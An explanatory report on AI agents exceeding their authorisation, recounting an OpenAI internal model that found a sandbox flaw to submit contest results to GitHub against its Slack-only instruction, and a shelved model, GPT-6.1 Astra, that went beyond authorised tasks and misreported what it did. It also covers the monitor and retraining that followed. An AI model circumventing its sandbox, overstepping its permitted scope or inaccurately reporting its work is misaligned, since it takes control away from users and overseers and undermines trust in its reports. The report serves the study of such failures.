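Agents sometimes go beyond what a user has authorised without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model a task from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that should have blocked outside access, then submitted its results on GitHub as the contest instructed.

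Two limits failed here. The written instruction conflicted with another one, and the enforced permission had a bug. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission. OpenAI says that such models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction like this, which in effect gave the system a fallback. That fallback depended partly on the models' lack of persistence, so it disappeared when a more persistent model arrived.

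OpenAI paused access to the model. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the new one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI doesn't report the effects of the training and the monitor separately.

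In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on how it told users about its work. The press reports don't include how often either behaviour occurred.

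The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A reward for completion encourages persistence, but neither OpenAI's July account nor the September reports blame reinforcement learning after imitation. OpenAI still planned to investigate what had made GPT-6.1 Astra worse at staying within its scope.
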